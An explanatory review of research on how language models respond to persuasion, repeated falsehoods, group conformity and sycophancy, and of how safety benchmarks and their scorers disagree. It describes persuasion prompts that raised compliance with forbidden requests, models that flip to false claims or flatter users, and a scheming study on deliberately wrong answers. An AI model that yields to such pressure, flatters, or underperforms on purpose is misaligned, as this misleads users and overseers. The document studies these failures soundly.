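Most tests so far measure what happens after a short exchange. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested the effect of persistence, in a study described by Hedrih (2026) in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "all fungi are plants," and presented each one to seven models, 50 times in a row in a single conversation with each model. People who did not know which model had written a reply then judged whether it affirmed the false statement.

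GPT-3.5, the oldest of the models, affirmed falsehoods in 12.3% of its replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 0.08%, or 4 of 5,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 3.1%, and the other four stayed below 1.5%. Newer models had replaced all seven by the time the study appeared in 2026, so the study is better evidence of how widely models can differ than of how current models behave.

The result for GPT-3.5 depends heavily on when the test stops. The model affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time it saw them and 18 the fiftieth time. A test with one message per conversation would have found a rate of 3%. Neither that figure nor the 12.3% average shows how often the model would affirm a statement that a very stubborn user kept repeating. In some conversations the model switched back and forth, so its answer at any given point was partly due to chance.

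The 5,000 replies come from 100 conversations, so, like the 500 repeats at Wharton, they are not independent pieces of evidence. Once a model has agreed with a falsehood, its agreement becomes part of the input for its next reply. Claude's four errors could all have come from a single conversation.

The researchers also replaced repetition with argument, using 33 increasingly forceful messages that ended in insults, and the ranking of the seven models changed. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had the highest rate, affirming falsehoods in 22.2% of its replies. But Kelley, in *Study*, the university's own account, attributes this mostly to sarcastic answers that could not be interpreted reliably. A sarcastic "yes, of course" may have counted as agreement, so DeepSeek's rate reflects the scoring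 at least as much as the model.

Repetition may not work on a model as social pressure. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared a wrong answer attributed to a named speaker with the same kind of answer inserted into the text without a speaker. One named speaker moved the model in 51.3% of cases, while one unattributed answer moved it in 91.6%. Six named speakers moved it in 62.7% of cases, and six unattributed repetitions in 74.7%. If the same holds for conversations like those in the Arizona study, GPT-3.5 may have drifted towards the falsehoods largely because they took up more and more of its input text, regardless of who stated them.

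## Whether the prompt applies the social influence it names

The Wharton researchers used the name "authority" for two different prompts. In the 2025 prompt, the user told the model that a famous AI developer had vouched for the request. In the 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues, a famous scientist appeared in an imagined scene and asked the question herself. A customer who falsely claims to be a manager, by contrast, is claiming a rank that would let him approve a refund, rather than expertise. A shop could not tell from the label "authority" which result, if either, applied to him.

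Whether a prompt applies the social influence it names is a question of manipulation validity, which Lin discusses within a "dual-validity framework" first posted in 2025. Lin argues that research on language models has to establish both what a score means, as psychologists do when they build tests, and whether a treatment caused a change, as they do when they run experiments. Both are necessary because the same reply often serves as a measurement of some property and as the outcome of an experiment.

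One of Lin's examples is a prompt that tells a model that everyone holds some opinion and then asks for its view. The model may well agree more often. People who agree under that pressure may be protecting their status or trying to avoid exclusion from the group, but the result doesn't show that anything similar happened in the model. Such sentences may just tend to come before agreement in the training text. Lin counts this as a failure of manipulation validity even though the prompt changed the output.

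A less demanding standard requires only that the claim of authority itself, and not something that came with it, caused the change. Even this is hard to meet, because one cue can change what a model infers about the rest of the situation. Lin describes an experiment in which Gui and Toubia raised a product's price from $5 to $8. The model apparently responded as if competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, and simulated demand at first rose with the price. Stating the competitors' prices in the prompt made them unnaturally prominent, which was a new problem. Similarly, a claim to be a manager might lead a model to infer that the person knows the refund rules and has already inspected the coat.

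### Rival explanations

Suppose that a persuasive prompt raises compliance and that its control has the same length and tone. Several explanations remain:

- Learned human-like response: people in the training text defer to experts and return favours, and the model reproduces the pattern.
- Recall: the training text describes famous experiments such as Asch's, and the model produces the published result.
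- Implied instruction: the prompt hints at the answer the user wants, and the model supplies it.
- Reasonable use of evidence: an expert's endorsement is some reason to think that a request is legitimate.
- Role-play: the prompt sets a scene, and the model writes what a character in it would do.

In their 2025 paper, Meincke and colleagues favour the learned response. They call it "parahuman", meaning that models behave as if they had human motives, whether or not they have any. They suggest a pattern in the training text for each principle. For example, titles and credentials often come before words such as "should" and "must", and compliments often come before requests for help. Later training, in which people reward polite and cooperative replies, may strengthen the tendency. They consider this the most plausible account but say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

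Persuasion still worked in 2026 with the models' written reasoning switched on. The researchers took this as a sign that the susceptibility lies below explicit reasoning, but it is at least as good a sign that the models were using evidence. If a request from an expert really is more likely to be legitimate, careful thought should not remove the effect.

The surveys that Meincke and Shapiro described to Dolan are more informative, because a survey of people influenced the models and a survey of AIs did not. Both surveys would have hinted equally clearly at the wanted answer, so this difference counts against the explanation that the models followed an implied instruction. It does not show whether the models gave a learned response or used the survey as evidence, since people's opinions are also better evidence than AIs' opinions of what people find acceptable.

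The 2026 study may well be measuring role-play. Four of the seven published example prompt pairs (authority, liking, social proof and unity) cast the model as a student. In the unity pair, a fictional relative of the student asks the question. The control has the same student but a stranger asks, so the role alone cannot produce the lift. But the lift may reflect what the model expects a student to tell a relative, rather than how it would treat a real user who claimed some bond with it.

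In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps in research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. In one experiment, models gave wrong answers to questions on dangerous subjects after researchers instructed them to, but they may have done so only because models tend to follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

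They also suggest keeping the structure of a test and changing its cover story. A model that wavers between an order to finish its work and an order to shut down might waver in the same way when choosing between two desserts, which would make the first result less alarming. A shop could apply this to the refund agent by having the supposed manager ask for something harmless, such as a different courier. If his claim to be a manager changes that decision just as much, the original test probably measures how much weight the agent gives any instruction from a manager, rather than a particular weakness in its refusals.

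### What an earlier answer changes

In the persuasive version of the 2026 commitment test, the user first asks an easier question on a related subject, the model answers it in full, and the user then makes the real request. The control is the real request alone, so the two versions differ in everything the earlier exchange adds.

The model may be staying consistent with what it has already done, as the label implies. It may instead be continuing a pattern, since a conversation that contains one full technical answer is likely to contain another. Lin makes the general point that consistency between a model's replies can come from how it generates conversation rather than from an underlying trait. A third possibility is that the easier question changed how the model interpreted the user's purpose, since someone who begins with a less sensitive question may look more like a student.

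Three controls would distinguish between these explanations. The table shows whether each explanation predicts compliance near the persuasive version's 83% or near the original control's 47%.

| Control | Consistency | Continued pattern | Changed reading of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user quotes the earlier question and answer as an exchange with a different assistant | Low | High | High |
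| The user asks both questions together, so the model has answered neither | Low | Low | High |
| The model answers the easier question, then a new user makes the real request | High | High | Low |

Quoting the exchange distinguishes consistency from a continued pattern. Asking both questions together, or bringing in a new user, distinguishes both from a changed reading of purpose. If several causes are at work, compliance will fall somewhere in between. A version with an unrelated earlier exchange would also be worth running, to check whether any friendly opening raises compliance.

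Comparison with the bare request can't distinguish between any of the three explanations, because all of them predict higher compliance than the bare request gets. In both versions of the study's reciprocity prompt, the user supplies related instructions, and the versions differ only in the effort that went into copying them. Both got much less compliance than the bare request. Related technical text therefore doesn't seem to be enough to raise compliance, and the model's own earlier answer probably matters. This second comparison is rough, because a user who already has such instructions may also look more suspicious.

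Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran a control of this sort on a related effect in *Kernels of Selfhood*. People who write an essay against their own views often move towards its position, mainly when they believe they chose to write it. Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated subject, and then asked it to rate him from its broad knowledge rather than from the essay. In half of 900 conversations, they told the model it could choose which essay to write, although one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they told it which essay to write.

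Ratings after favourable and hostile essays differed by 2.32 standard deviations when the model had a nominal choice and by 1.76 when it had none. About three-quarters of the gap therefore appeared without any choice. This pattern is unusual in people, but would be expected if the model were continuing in the tone of its essay. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and interpret only the additional shift with choice as an analogue of human self-consistency. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, did not explain that additional shift.

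The published commentary *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* rejects the interpretation, arguing that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can drastically change a model's replies even if the model has nothing like a self. The two sets of instructions did differ in more than the offer of a choice, since only one explained that the researchers already had plenty of the other kind of essay. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr's team denied attributing human qualities to the model and presented new data in defence of the finding. Whoever is right about the last quarter, a forecast based on the human theory would have missed most of the effect by predicting little change when the model was following orders.

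### Naming the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses a set of experiments called PsyAgentBench to test several of the rival explanations at once. Each classic experiment appears in four versions. The prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task, and the content is either the textbook original or invented material with the same structure. The invented version of Asch's experiment, for instance, replaces the lines with strings of made-up symbols to match. If an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, it is unlikely to be a general susceptibility, and if it disappears with invented content, it probably depends on recall.

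Bose also varied the model's persona, using one sentence that described it as agreeable, one that described it as sceptical and independent, or no such sentence. Each condition had 20 runs of 8 to 12 items, and the released data contain 41,904 trials. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

In the Asch experiment, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model replied. Without a persona, it went along with them at these rates:

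| Model | Task | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | Textbook lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | Invented symbols | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Textbook lines | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Invented symbols | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Textbook lines | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Invented symbols | 0.9% | 0.8% |

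Each figure comes from 120 trials, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, its output included the correct answer before switching to the group's, so it had not misjudged the lines. In one case, the output gave the group's consensus as the reason for switching.

An implied instruction explains this better than recall of Asch's published figures, because announcing a conformity experiment practically instructs the model to conform. Recall fits the results poorly, since the model conformed more than twice as often as Asch's students and still conformed 39.2% of the time with symbols that Bose invented. Bose proposes giving the task a wrong label, such as calling the Asch task a study of anchoring, to find out whether the model follows the label or recognises the experiment. No one has tried this yet. Naming an experiment also reveals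 that the conversation is a test, which may itself change a model's behaviour.

Recall looks much more likely for Llama 3.3 70B. With an agreeable persona and the experiment named, the model conformed in 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines and 3.8% with the invented symbols. A researcher using only the textbook version might have reported that it conforms at roughly the human rate. Part of the drop may have another cause, since the Llama models made mistakes on up to 10% of the symbol items even without a group. With the same persona, gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%.

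Bose ran the other experiments only on gpt-oss-120B. Anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, and its index is 0 when the number has no influence and 1 when the estimate follows it completely. Framing is the tendency to prefer a safe option more when a problem describes gains than when it describes losses. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with a project because money has already been spent on it. Framing and sunk-cost effects are measured as differences between proportions, so 0.50 means 50 percentage points.

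| Effect, with no persona | Human baseline | Not named, textbook | Not named, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The anchoring results look like reasonable use of evidence. The arbitrary number had no effect when the model could already answer the question correctly. When the question concerned an invented commodity, the model repeated the number, which was the only information available. People tend to fall in between, because they partly know the answer and partly follow the anchor.

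The framing effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and it was stronger with invented content, so the model was not reciting the textbook result. It may have learned in general terms what a framing experiment is supposed to find. But Bose used only one textbook scenario and one invented one, so the difference between them may come from the particular stories. Each sunk-cost prompt stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. This makes the test fairly easy to pass, and a model might do worse when the choice is less clear.

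The persona sentence had no consistent effect either. The sceptical persona eliminated conformity, slightly weakened anchoring and reversed the framing effect when the prompt named the experiment. A single "susceptibility to bias" score that averaged these results would describe none of them, and Bose decided not to report one.

### Three ways an experiment can fail to transfer

Some of the experiments did not work as experiments on a model at all. Bose distinguishes three kinds of failure.

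In persona dominance, the persona determines the outcome, so the influence under test has no effect. In the reciprocity experiment, a scripted colleague either did the model a favour or didn't, then made a demanding request. The agreeable persona always complied and the sceptical one almost never did, with or without the favour. Without a persona, the favour raised compliance in one version of the task (a ratio of 1.23) and lowered it in another (0.77). Real agents also have something like a persona, since companies often use the system prompt to make them warm and helpful. Results from a persuasion test without that instruction could be badly wrong about how these agents respond to favours.

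Population collapse affects experiments that compare one participant with all the others. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences. To test a model for this bias, Bose compared its estimates with the preferences found by sampling the same model repeatedly. The samples agreed with one another far more than people do, so the model appeared to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points. The result reflects the lack of a varied population, and Bose does not treat it as a finding about the model's reasoning.

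Safety selection occurs when refusals remove different numbers of replies from the conditions being compared. In a study of favouritism, the model had to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. When the prompt named the textbook groups and the experiment, the model refused in 23.8% of trials without a persona, 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the sceptical one. Any difference in favouritism between these conditions may come from which replies were left. Bose's software at first recorded the refusals as unreadable output because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes.

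PsyAgentBench is better at exposing weak tests than at describing models in general. Four of its five completed effects come from one model, and all the runs used one provider and one randomness setting. The persona sentences also overlap with the outcomes, since a model described as valuing group harmony may go along with a group because it is following that description. The benchmark also does not explain away the Wharton results, because the published examples of those prompts never name a persuasion experiment.

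### Conformity on harder questions

Bose's experiment found almost no unprompted conformity, in contrast to the results of *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025). That paper's benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning or an understanding of context. A model answers alone, then again after six scripted agents have answered, sometimes following earlier rounds in which the same agents were right or wrong. The conformity rate is the share of questions a model got right alone that it then got wrong in the group.

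Weng and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the average for the largest model in each of five series, and separate results for two small models.

| What the other agents did | Average of five large models | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer | 23.5% | 95.3% | 35.3% |
| Were right in earlier rounds, then wrong | 31.3% | 79.4% | 31.5% |
| Were wrong in earlier rounds, then right | 47.2% | 27.5% | 91.2% |

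Bose suggests that some of the conformity in earlier studies may be a response to a label in the prompt. That would explain BenchForm's results only if its prompts named or strongly signaled a conformity experiment. The difficulty of the questions is a simpler explanation, because a model that is unsure of an answer has good reason to treat others' choices as information.

Other results fit this explanation. The large models followed the group more often when it had been right before. As the number of earlier rounds rose from one to five, the rate for Llama 3 70B rose from 33.9% to 44.4%. People might also follow colleagues more often as they saw them build a good record. To separate the effect of evidence from that of social pressure, a researcher could tell the model that the other agents usually get such questions wrong. The model should then stop following them if it was using their answers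 as evidence, but not if it was yielding to the majority.

The highest average in the table would be better described as distrust than conformity. In that condition, the other agents finish with the correct answer, and the model counts as conforming when it gives up that same answer. It has moved away from the group, perhaps because the group was wrong earlier. That may well be a serious failure in a system where several agents work together.

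The label "conformist" can mislead someone choosing between the two small models. Qwen2 7B was far more likely than Llama 3.1 8B to follow a wrong majority, but far less likely to reject a group that had been wrong and was now right. Llama would therefore look less "conformist" in the first condition, and Qwen2 in the second. Part of each rate may also be chance, because the rates include answers that would have changed if the researchers had just asked again.

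### Whether a forecast needs the human mechanism

A shop that only wants to predict wrongful payouts might reasonably ignore whether a prompt applies the social influence it names, as long as test scores correlate with payouts. Lin gives an example from outside persuasion. Ma and colleagues adapted a test of people's unconscious associations for language models, and its scores correlated at more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models later wrote. The test can therefore be useful whether or not models have an unconscious.

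The parahuman account doesn't require models to have human feelings either. If the cause lies in the human text that all developers train on, the same influences should work on models from different companies, and in 2026 they worked on models from three. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) made a broader case for behavioural experiments on language models. They expect these experiments to reveal patterns that performance benchmarks miss, and to become more valuable as models grow more opaque and are used in complex real-world settings. Their argument doesn't depend on the patterns having human causes.

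The trouble starts when someone applies a correlation to conditions that nobody has measured. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a psychological test is a measuring instrument calibrated on a particular population, and that it may measure something else, or nothing, in another. They express the response to a single test item as

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the observed response, α is the item's baseline and ξ (xi) is the property the test is meant to measure. The loading λ (lambda) is how strongly the response depends on that property, and ε is noise. In a persuasion test, ξ might be susceptibility to authority and X the model's compliance in one scenario.

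Scores are comparable between two groups only if members with the same ξ have the same distribution of responses, whichever group they belong to, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. If λ is large for people and close to zero for models, we can learn a lot about a person from a score but almost nothing about a model. Sühr and colleagues cite work by Jung and colleagues, who found that questionnaires designed for people on sexism, racism and morality ranked models differently from how the models' behaviour on related tasks ranked them.

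They also warn against tests that the favoured theory is almost certain to pass. Average human scores on a personality questionnaire are often near the middle of the scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item will also score near the middle, because agreement raises the trait score on some items and lowers it on others. The similarity is therefore poor evidence of a human-like personality. A rise in compliance after a persuasive prompt has the same weakness, since all five rival explanations predict it. The commitment controls would be a harder test because their results could contradict the consistency explanation.

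Good validity statistics don't establish that a prompt applies the social influence it names. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four older models a questionnaire about online shopping and found that the models' answers generally met the usual criteria for validity. The researchers started each questionnaire with a random answer to a random question, and the model then answered the rest with all the earlier answers in view. The answers may have agreed with one another because the model was continuing from the earlier ones, which would produce correlations even if it had no attitude to shopping.

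Theories of human behavior can also predict the wrong direction for an effect. In a simulated Milgram experiment that Lin describes, models with a highly agreeable persona stopped giving shocks much earlier than models with no persona. The assumption that agreeable people go along with others would have predicted the opposite, though it fits Bose's version of the Asch experiment, in which an agreeable persona made models more likely to follow the group.

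Summerfield and colleagues similarly note that an actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how he will behave off stage. If a model complies because it gives weight to unsupported claims, the result will probably carry over to a refund chat, but it may not if the model is acting out a scene, since the refund chat has none.

Working out which of these is true can take nearly as much work as measuring the failure directly. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls a version of this problem the extrapolator's circle. To know whether a result carries over to a new setting, you need to know a lot about that setting, and by then you may not need the original result. You can avoid this by checking only the points where the two settings are most likely to differ. For the refund agent, that might mean removing the imagined scene and adding the shop's own instructions, which takes an afternoon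 and doesn't involve real customers.

### An update that leaves the score unchanged

Suppose that a supplier updates the model behind the refund agent. The laboratory's standard authority test, which puts a manager in an imagined scene, gives a lift of 20 points both before and after. Two more versions of the test, also with invented results, show what may have changed:

| Version of the test | Lift before update | Lift after update |
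|---|---|---|
| A manager in an imagined scene asks for a refund (the standard test) | 20 points | 20 points |
| A customer in an ordinary refund chat claims to be a manager | 18 points | 3 points |
| A customer makes the same claim, but the staff list shows that he does not work there | 2 points | 3 points |

Before the update, the model treated the claim as evidence and largely ignored it when the staff list contradicted it. After the update, the claim has little effect in an ordinary chat, and most of the standard score comes from the model acting out the scene. A forecast based on the old correlation would still predict the old number of wrongful payouts, which is now far too high. An update could just as easily lead a model that used to comply only in imagined scenes to believe real customers, and the standard score would not reveal the change.

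If the data include many updates that changed the cause of a score, a correlation measured across many models and versions will be weak, and a forecaster who relies only on correlations will know not to trust it. But thirty shops that all used models of the older type could show a strong correlation until an update broke it, because their data would include no earlier change of that kind.

For the forecast to hold, the cause of the score had to stay the same, but it didn't have to be a human mechanism. Before the update, the model was weighing evidence, which is arguably not deference to authority, and the standard test still predicted its behaviour in the refund chat. In Sühr and colleagues' terms, the shop needs measurement invariance between the old model and the new one, but not between models and people.

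The cause also determines which remedy will work. Giving the agent access to the staff list would have fixed nearly all of the problem before the update but almost none of it afterward. A shop that reruns all three versions whenever the model changes would notice the drop from 18 points to 3 and know to collect new production data before using the old correlation again.

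## Whether the scored response is the failure at issue

A prompt can apply exactly the intended influence and still give a misleading result if researchers count the wrong replies as failures. The test's outcome validity depends on how well the replies they count match the failure at issue.

### Four things compliance can mean

A compliance score can mix up four things:

- Answering at all: the model engages with the request.
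- Answering correctly: what the model says is true, or what it does works.
- Enabling harm: the reply makes it easier for somebody to cause a loss or an injury.
- Breaking the deployer's rules: the reply goes against the instructions of the company that runs the system.

Suppose the shop in the example of the man with the late coat accepts returns for 30 days, lets its agent refund up to £20 without any checks, and tells the agent not to discuss other shops.

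| What the agent does | Answers | Correct | Enables harm | Breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the 30-day limit and pays nothing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Accurately describes a rival shop's returns policy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tries to pay for the late coat, but gets the command wrong | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Refunds £15 for a scarf that the man never bought | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
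| Pays for the late coat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A scorer that counts any answer as a failure would report five failures here, one that counts only broken rules would report three, and one that counts only losses would report two. The shop might reasonably care about either of the last two numbers, but the first is of no use to it.

The Wharton study uses a three-level score that reserves full compliance for replies with details such as quantities. This comes closer than a yes-or-no score to measuring whether a reply helps someone do harm, but the details could still be wrong. A model that agrees to a forbidden request but gives useless instructions has failed to refuse, yet the person who asked is no better equipped to do harm. Wrong details therefore matter for claims about harm but not for claims about refusal.

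### Compliance that is not a failure

Deferring to someone with real authority is often correct. If the shop lets managers waive the deadline and a manager with a verified login asks for a waiver, the agent should pay. A test that only counts compliance with "a manager" does not distinguish this from gullibility. The test needs scenarios with both real and false authority, and an agent that refuses everybody should score badly.

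A model that changes its answer raises a similar problem, because the change may be a correction. *SycEval* tests sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, by objecting to models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. It found sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases, but this total includes changes to a correct answer (43.52% of cases) as well as changes to a wrong one (14.66%). About three-quarters of the changes counted as sycophancy therefore improved the answer.

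A model that drops a wrong answer when someone objects hasn't necessarily used good judgement, since it might drop any answer that someone objects to. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* addresses this by measuring both whether models accept correct suggestions and whether they resist incorrect ones. A model that accepted 90% of correct suggestions and 10% of incorrect ones would be telling them apart, while one that accepted 90% and 80% would mostly be giving way.

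Whether giving way is a failure also depends on the content of the objection. *SycEval* escalates from a bare objection to a claim of expertise, then an invented justification, then a fake citation. A bare objection gives the model almost nothing new to consider. A citation looks like evidence, so giving way to it is a clear failure only if the model could have known it was fake.

Benchmarks often tell a model to answer in a fixed format so that software can grade it, and this instruction can change the replies. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, moved such an instruction from the objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, one small model then abandoned correct answers 19.0 percentage points more often, and another did so 7.8 points less often. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, so its position may not be the only cause.

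### The same replies under five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the choice of scorer matters. They separated the prompts from the scorer in each of five benchmarks of harmful requests, all of which draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. A scorer is a judge model plus its instructions, scale and threshold.

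They then ran 13 open models on all five sets of prompts and applied all five scorers to each set of replies, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Four of the models were standard, six were versions that other developers had trained further, and three were "abliterated", meaning modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Each model answered each prompt only once, so all the scorers judged the same reply, and differences between scorers cannot come from the model phrasing its answer differently.

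The prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, show how large those differences can be:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Approximate unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing reply that does not refuse | 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates a usage policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

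These scorers roughly match different meanings of compliance. ForbiddenQuestions detects whether the model answers at all, HEx-PHI detects violations of an AI company's rules rather than the shop's, and JailbreakBench comes closest to detecting whether a response enables harm. None of the five criteria measures whether the answer is correct, and a confident wrong answer could easily seem convincing.

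Across the whole study, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points between scorers and 9.9 between prompt sets. Scorers mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell consider suggestive rather than conclusive. Each model answered each prompt only once, so chance may have added to the differences between prompt sets. It would not have added to the differences between scorers in the same way, so it probably doesn't explain why scorers mattered more.

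Scorers that differ only in strictness would rank the models in the same order. The ranking changed little at the extremes, where Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. Positions in the middle varied more with the prompts and scorer. One model trained further for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions, and two others moved across six. These rankings leave out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which judged nearly everything unsafe.

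A company is unlikely to need a benchmark to reject a model whose refusals have been removed. It is more likely to need one to compare several plausible candidates, which is where a single benchmark's ranking is least reliable. The study does not establish which ranking is right, because no human reviewers settled the disputed cases. It also compares whole scorers without testing their parts separately, so the differences could come from the judge model, its instructions or the threshold.

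### The multitrait-multimethod test

Campbell and Fiske proposed a general test of whether scores reflect the intended trait or the method used to measure it. Researchers measure several traits with several methods and put all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that share only a method.

In this invented example, the traits are two harms and the methods are two benchmarks, A and B. Each number measures how similarly two scores rank the same models.

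| | Fraud, A | Privacy, A | Fraud, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, A | 0.70 | | |
| Fraud, B | 0.85 | 0.50 | |
| Privacy, B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The fraud scores from benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.85, which is higher than the correlation between fraud and privacy within A (0.70) or within B (0.65), so fraud passes. Privacy fails because its two scores correlate at only 0.30. A's privacy score correlates more strongly with B's fraud score (0.50) than with B's privacy score, so labeling both privacy scores "privacy" would be misleading.

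Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied the same comparison to ten categories of harm, averaging over all the benchmarks that included each one:

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
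| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four categories met the criterion, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.94, so a repeat of the study could easily find that two or seven categories meet the criterion. The large gaps for hate, political campaigning and privacy are more convincing.

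Categories can also fail the test for different reasons. The benchmarks agree quite well about malware (0.782), but it fails because models that are unsafe in that category tend to be unsafe in all the others too, a pattern the abliterated models probably strengthen. Privacy fails because the benchmarks hardly agree at all. Some of the most disputed prompts asked how data breaches or surveillance cameras can expose private information. Some scorers penalised any substantive explanation, while others penalised an answer only if it gave step-by-step detail.

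Passing doesn't make a score suitable for every purpose either. For example, a fraud benchmark tests whether a model helps its user deceive someone else, but the shop needs to know whether its agent can be deceived.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy has no single agreed definition. Researchers have used the word for at least three behaviours:

- Changing a correct answer under pressure, which *SycEval* records as its harmful form of sycophancy.
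- Flattery, such as praising bad work or exaggerating the user's intelligence.
- Social validation, meaning excessive support for the user's feelings, actions or view of a situation.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 dealt with models openly giving way on checkable claims and only 12 with explicit praise or flattery. A test of whether a model abandons its answer might easily miss the behaviour that led OpenAI in 2025 to withdraw a GPT-4o update it described as overly flattering or agreeable.

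Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). On average, they rated unwarranted praise at 1.74, but conveying deference through tone or by avoiding criticism at only 0.21. Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, individual experts differed widely over what it includes. The reliability of one expert's ratings was 0.184, compared with 0.960 for the average of all 106. Two benchmarks that each rely on a different researcher's idea of sycophancy may therefore differ a lot.

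Social validation is hard to score because there is often no correct answer. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models' replies to requests for advice with replies that people had written online. The models validated the user in 72% of cases, while the people did so in 22%. That gap could mean that the models were too supportive or that the people were not supportive enough.

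Cheng and colleagues found a way round this. They took disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, had a model rewrite each one from the other party's point of view, and presented both versions to the models being tested. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of disputes. Researchers can identify this inconsistency without deciding who was right.

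Validation can also be appropriate, and a score that ignores this may reward coldness. *FIGS* (2026) scores eight models both for sycophancy and for withholding validation the user deserves. Under the ordinary prompt, 43.7% of conversations failed only for sycophancy and 4.3% only for withheld validation. Under a prompt that emphasised facts, the figures were 9.1% and 16.9%. Fewer conversations failed overall, but a sycophancy score alone would not have shown the fourfold rise in withheld validation. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the SycoDrift test labels how valid each user's claim is so that the grader can recognise appropriate agreement.

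### A scale for how sycophantic a reply seems

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire that needs no correct answer. They started with 30 statements drawn from research papers and dictionary definitions. In the first of three studies, 291 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on every statement. The researchers chose which statements to keep using factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that tend to receive similar ratings.

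A second study, with another 291 people, reduced the scale to eight statements in three groups. Uncritical agreement includes supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning assumptions. Obsequiousness includes excessive flattery and eagerness to please. Excitement includes enthusiasm about the conversation. A third study, with 295 people and different conversations, confirmed that three related groups fitted the ratings better than a single group.

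The researchers validated the scale on chatbots they had instructed either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge the user. On a scale from 1 to 5, the flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 in the second study and 3.94 in the third, compared with 2.70 and 2.92 for the challenging ones. This shows that the scale can detect a large, deliberate difference, but it is weaker evidence that the scale can rank two ordinary commercial models, which may differ far less.

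Three language models also used the scale to score 838 conversations, and their scores for the two kinds of chatbot differed by more than two points. The human raters' scores differed by 1.0 to 1.4 points. The human raters read only some of the conversations, so the comparison is rough, but a 4 from a person may not mean the same as a 4 from a language model.

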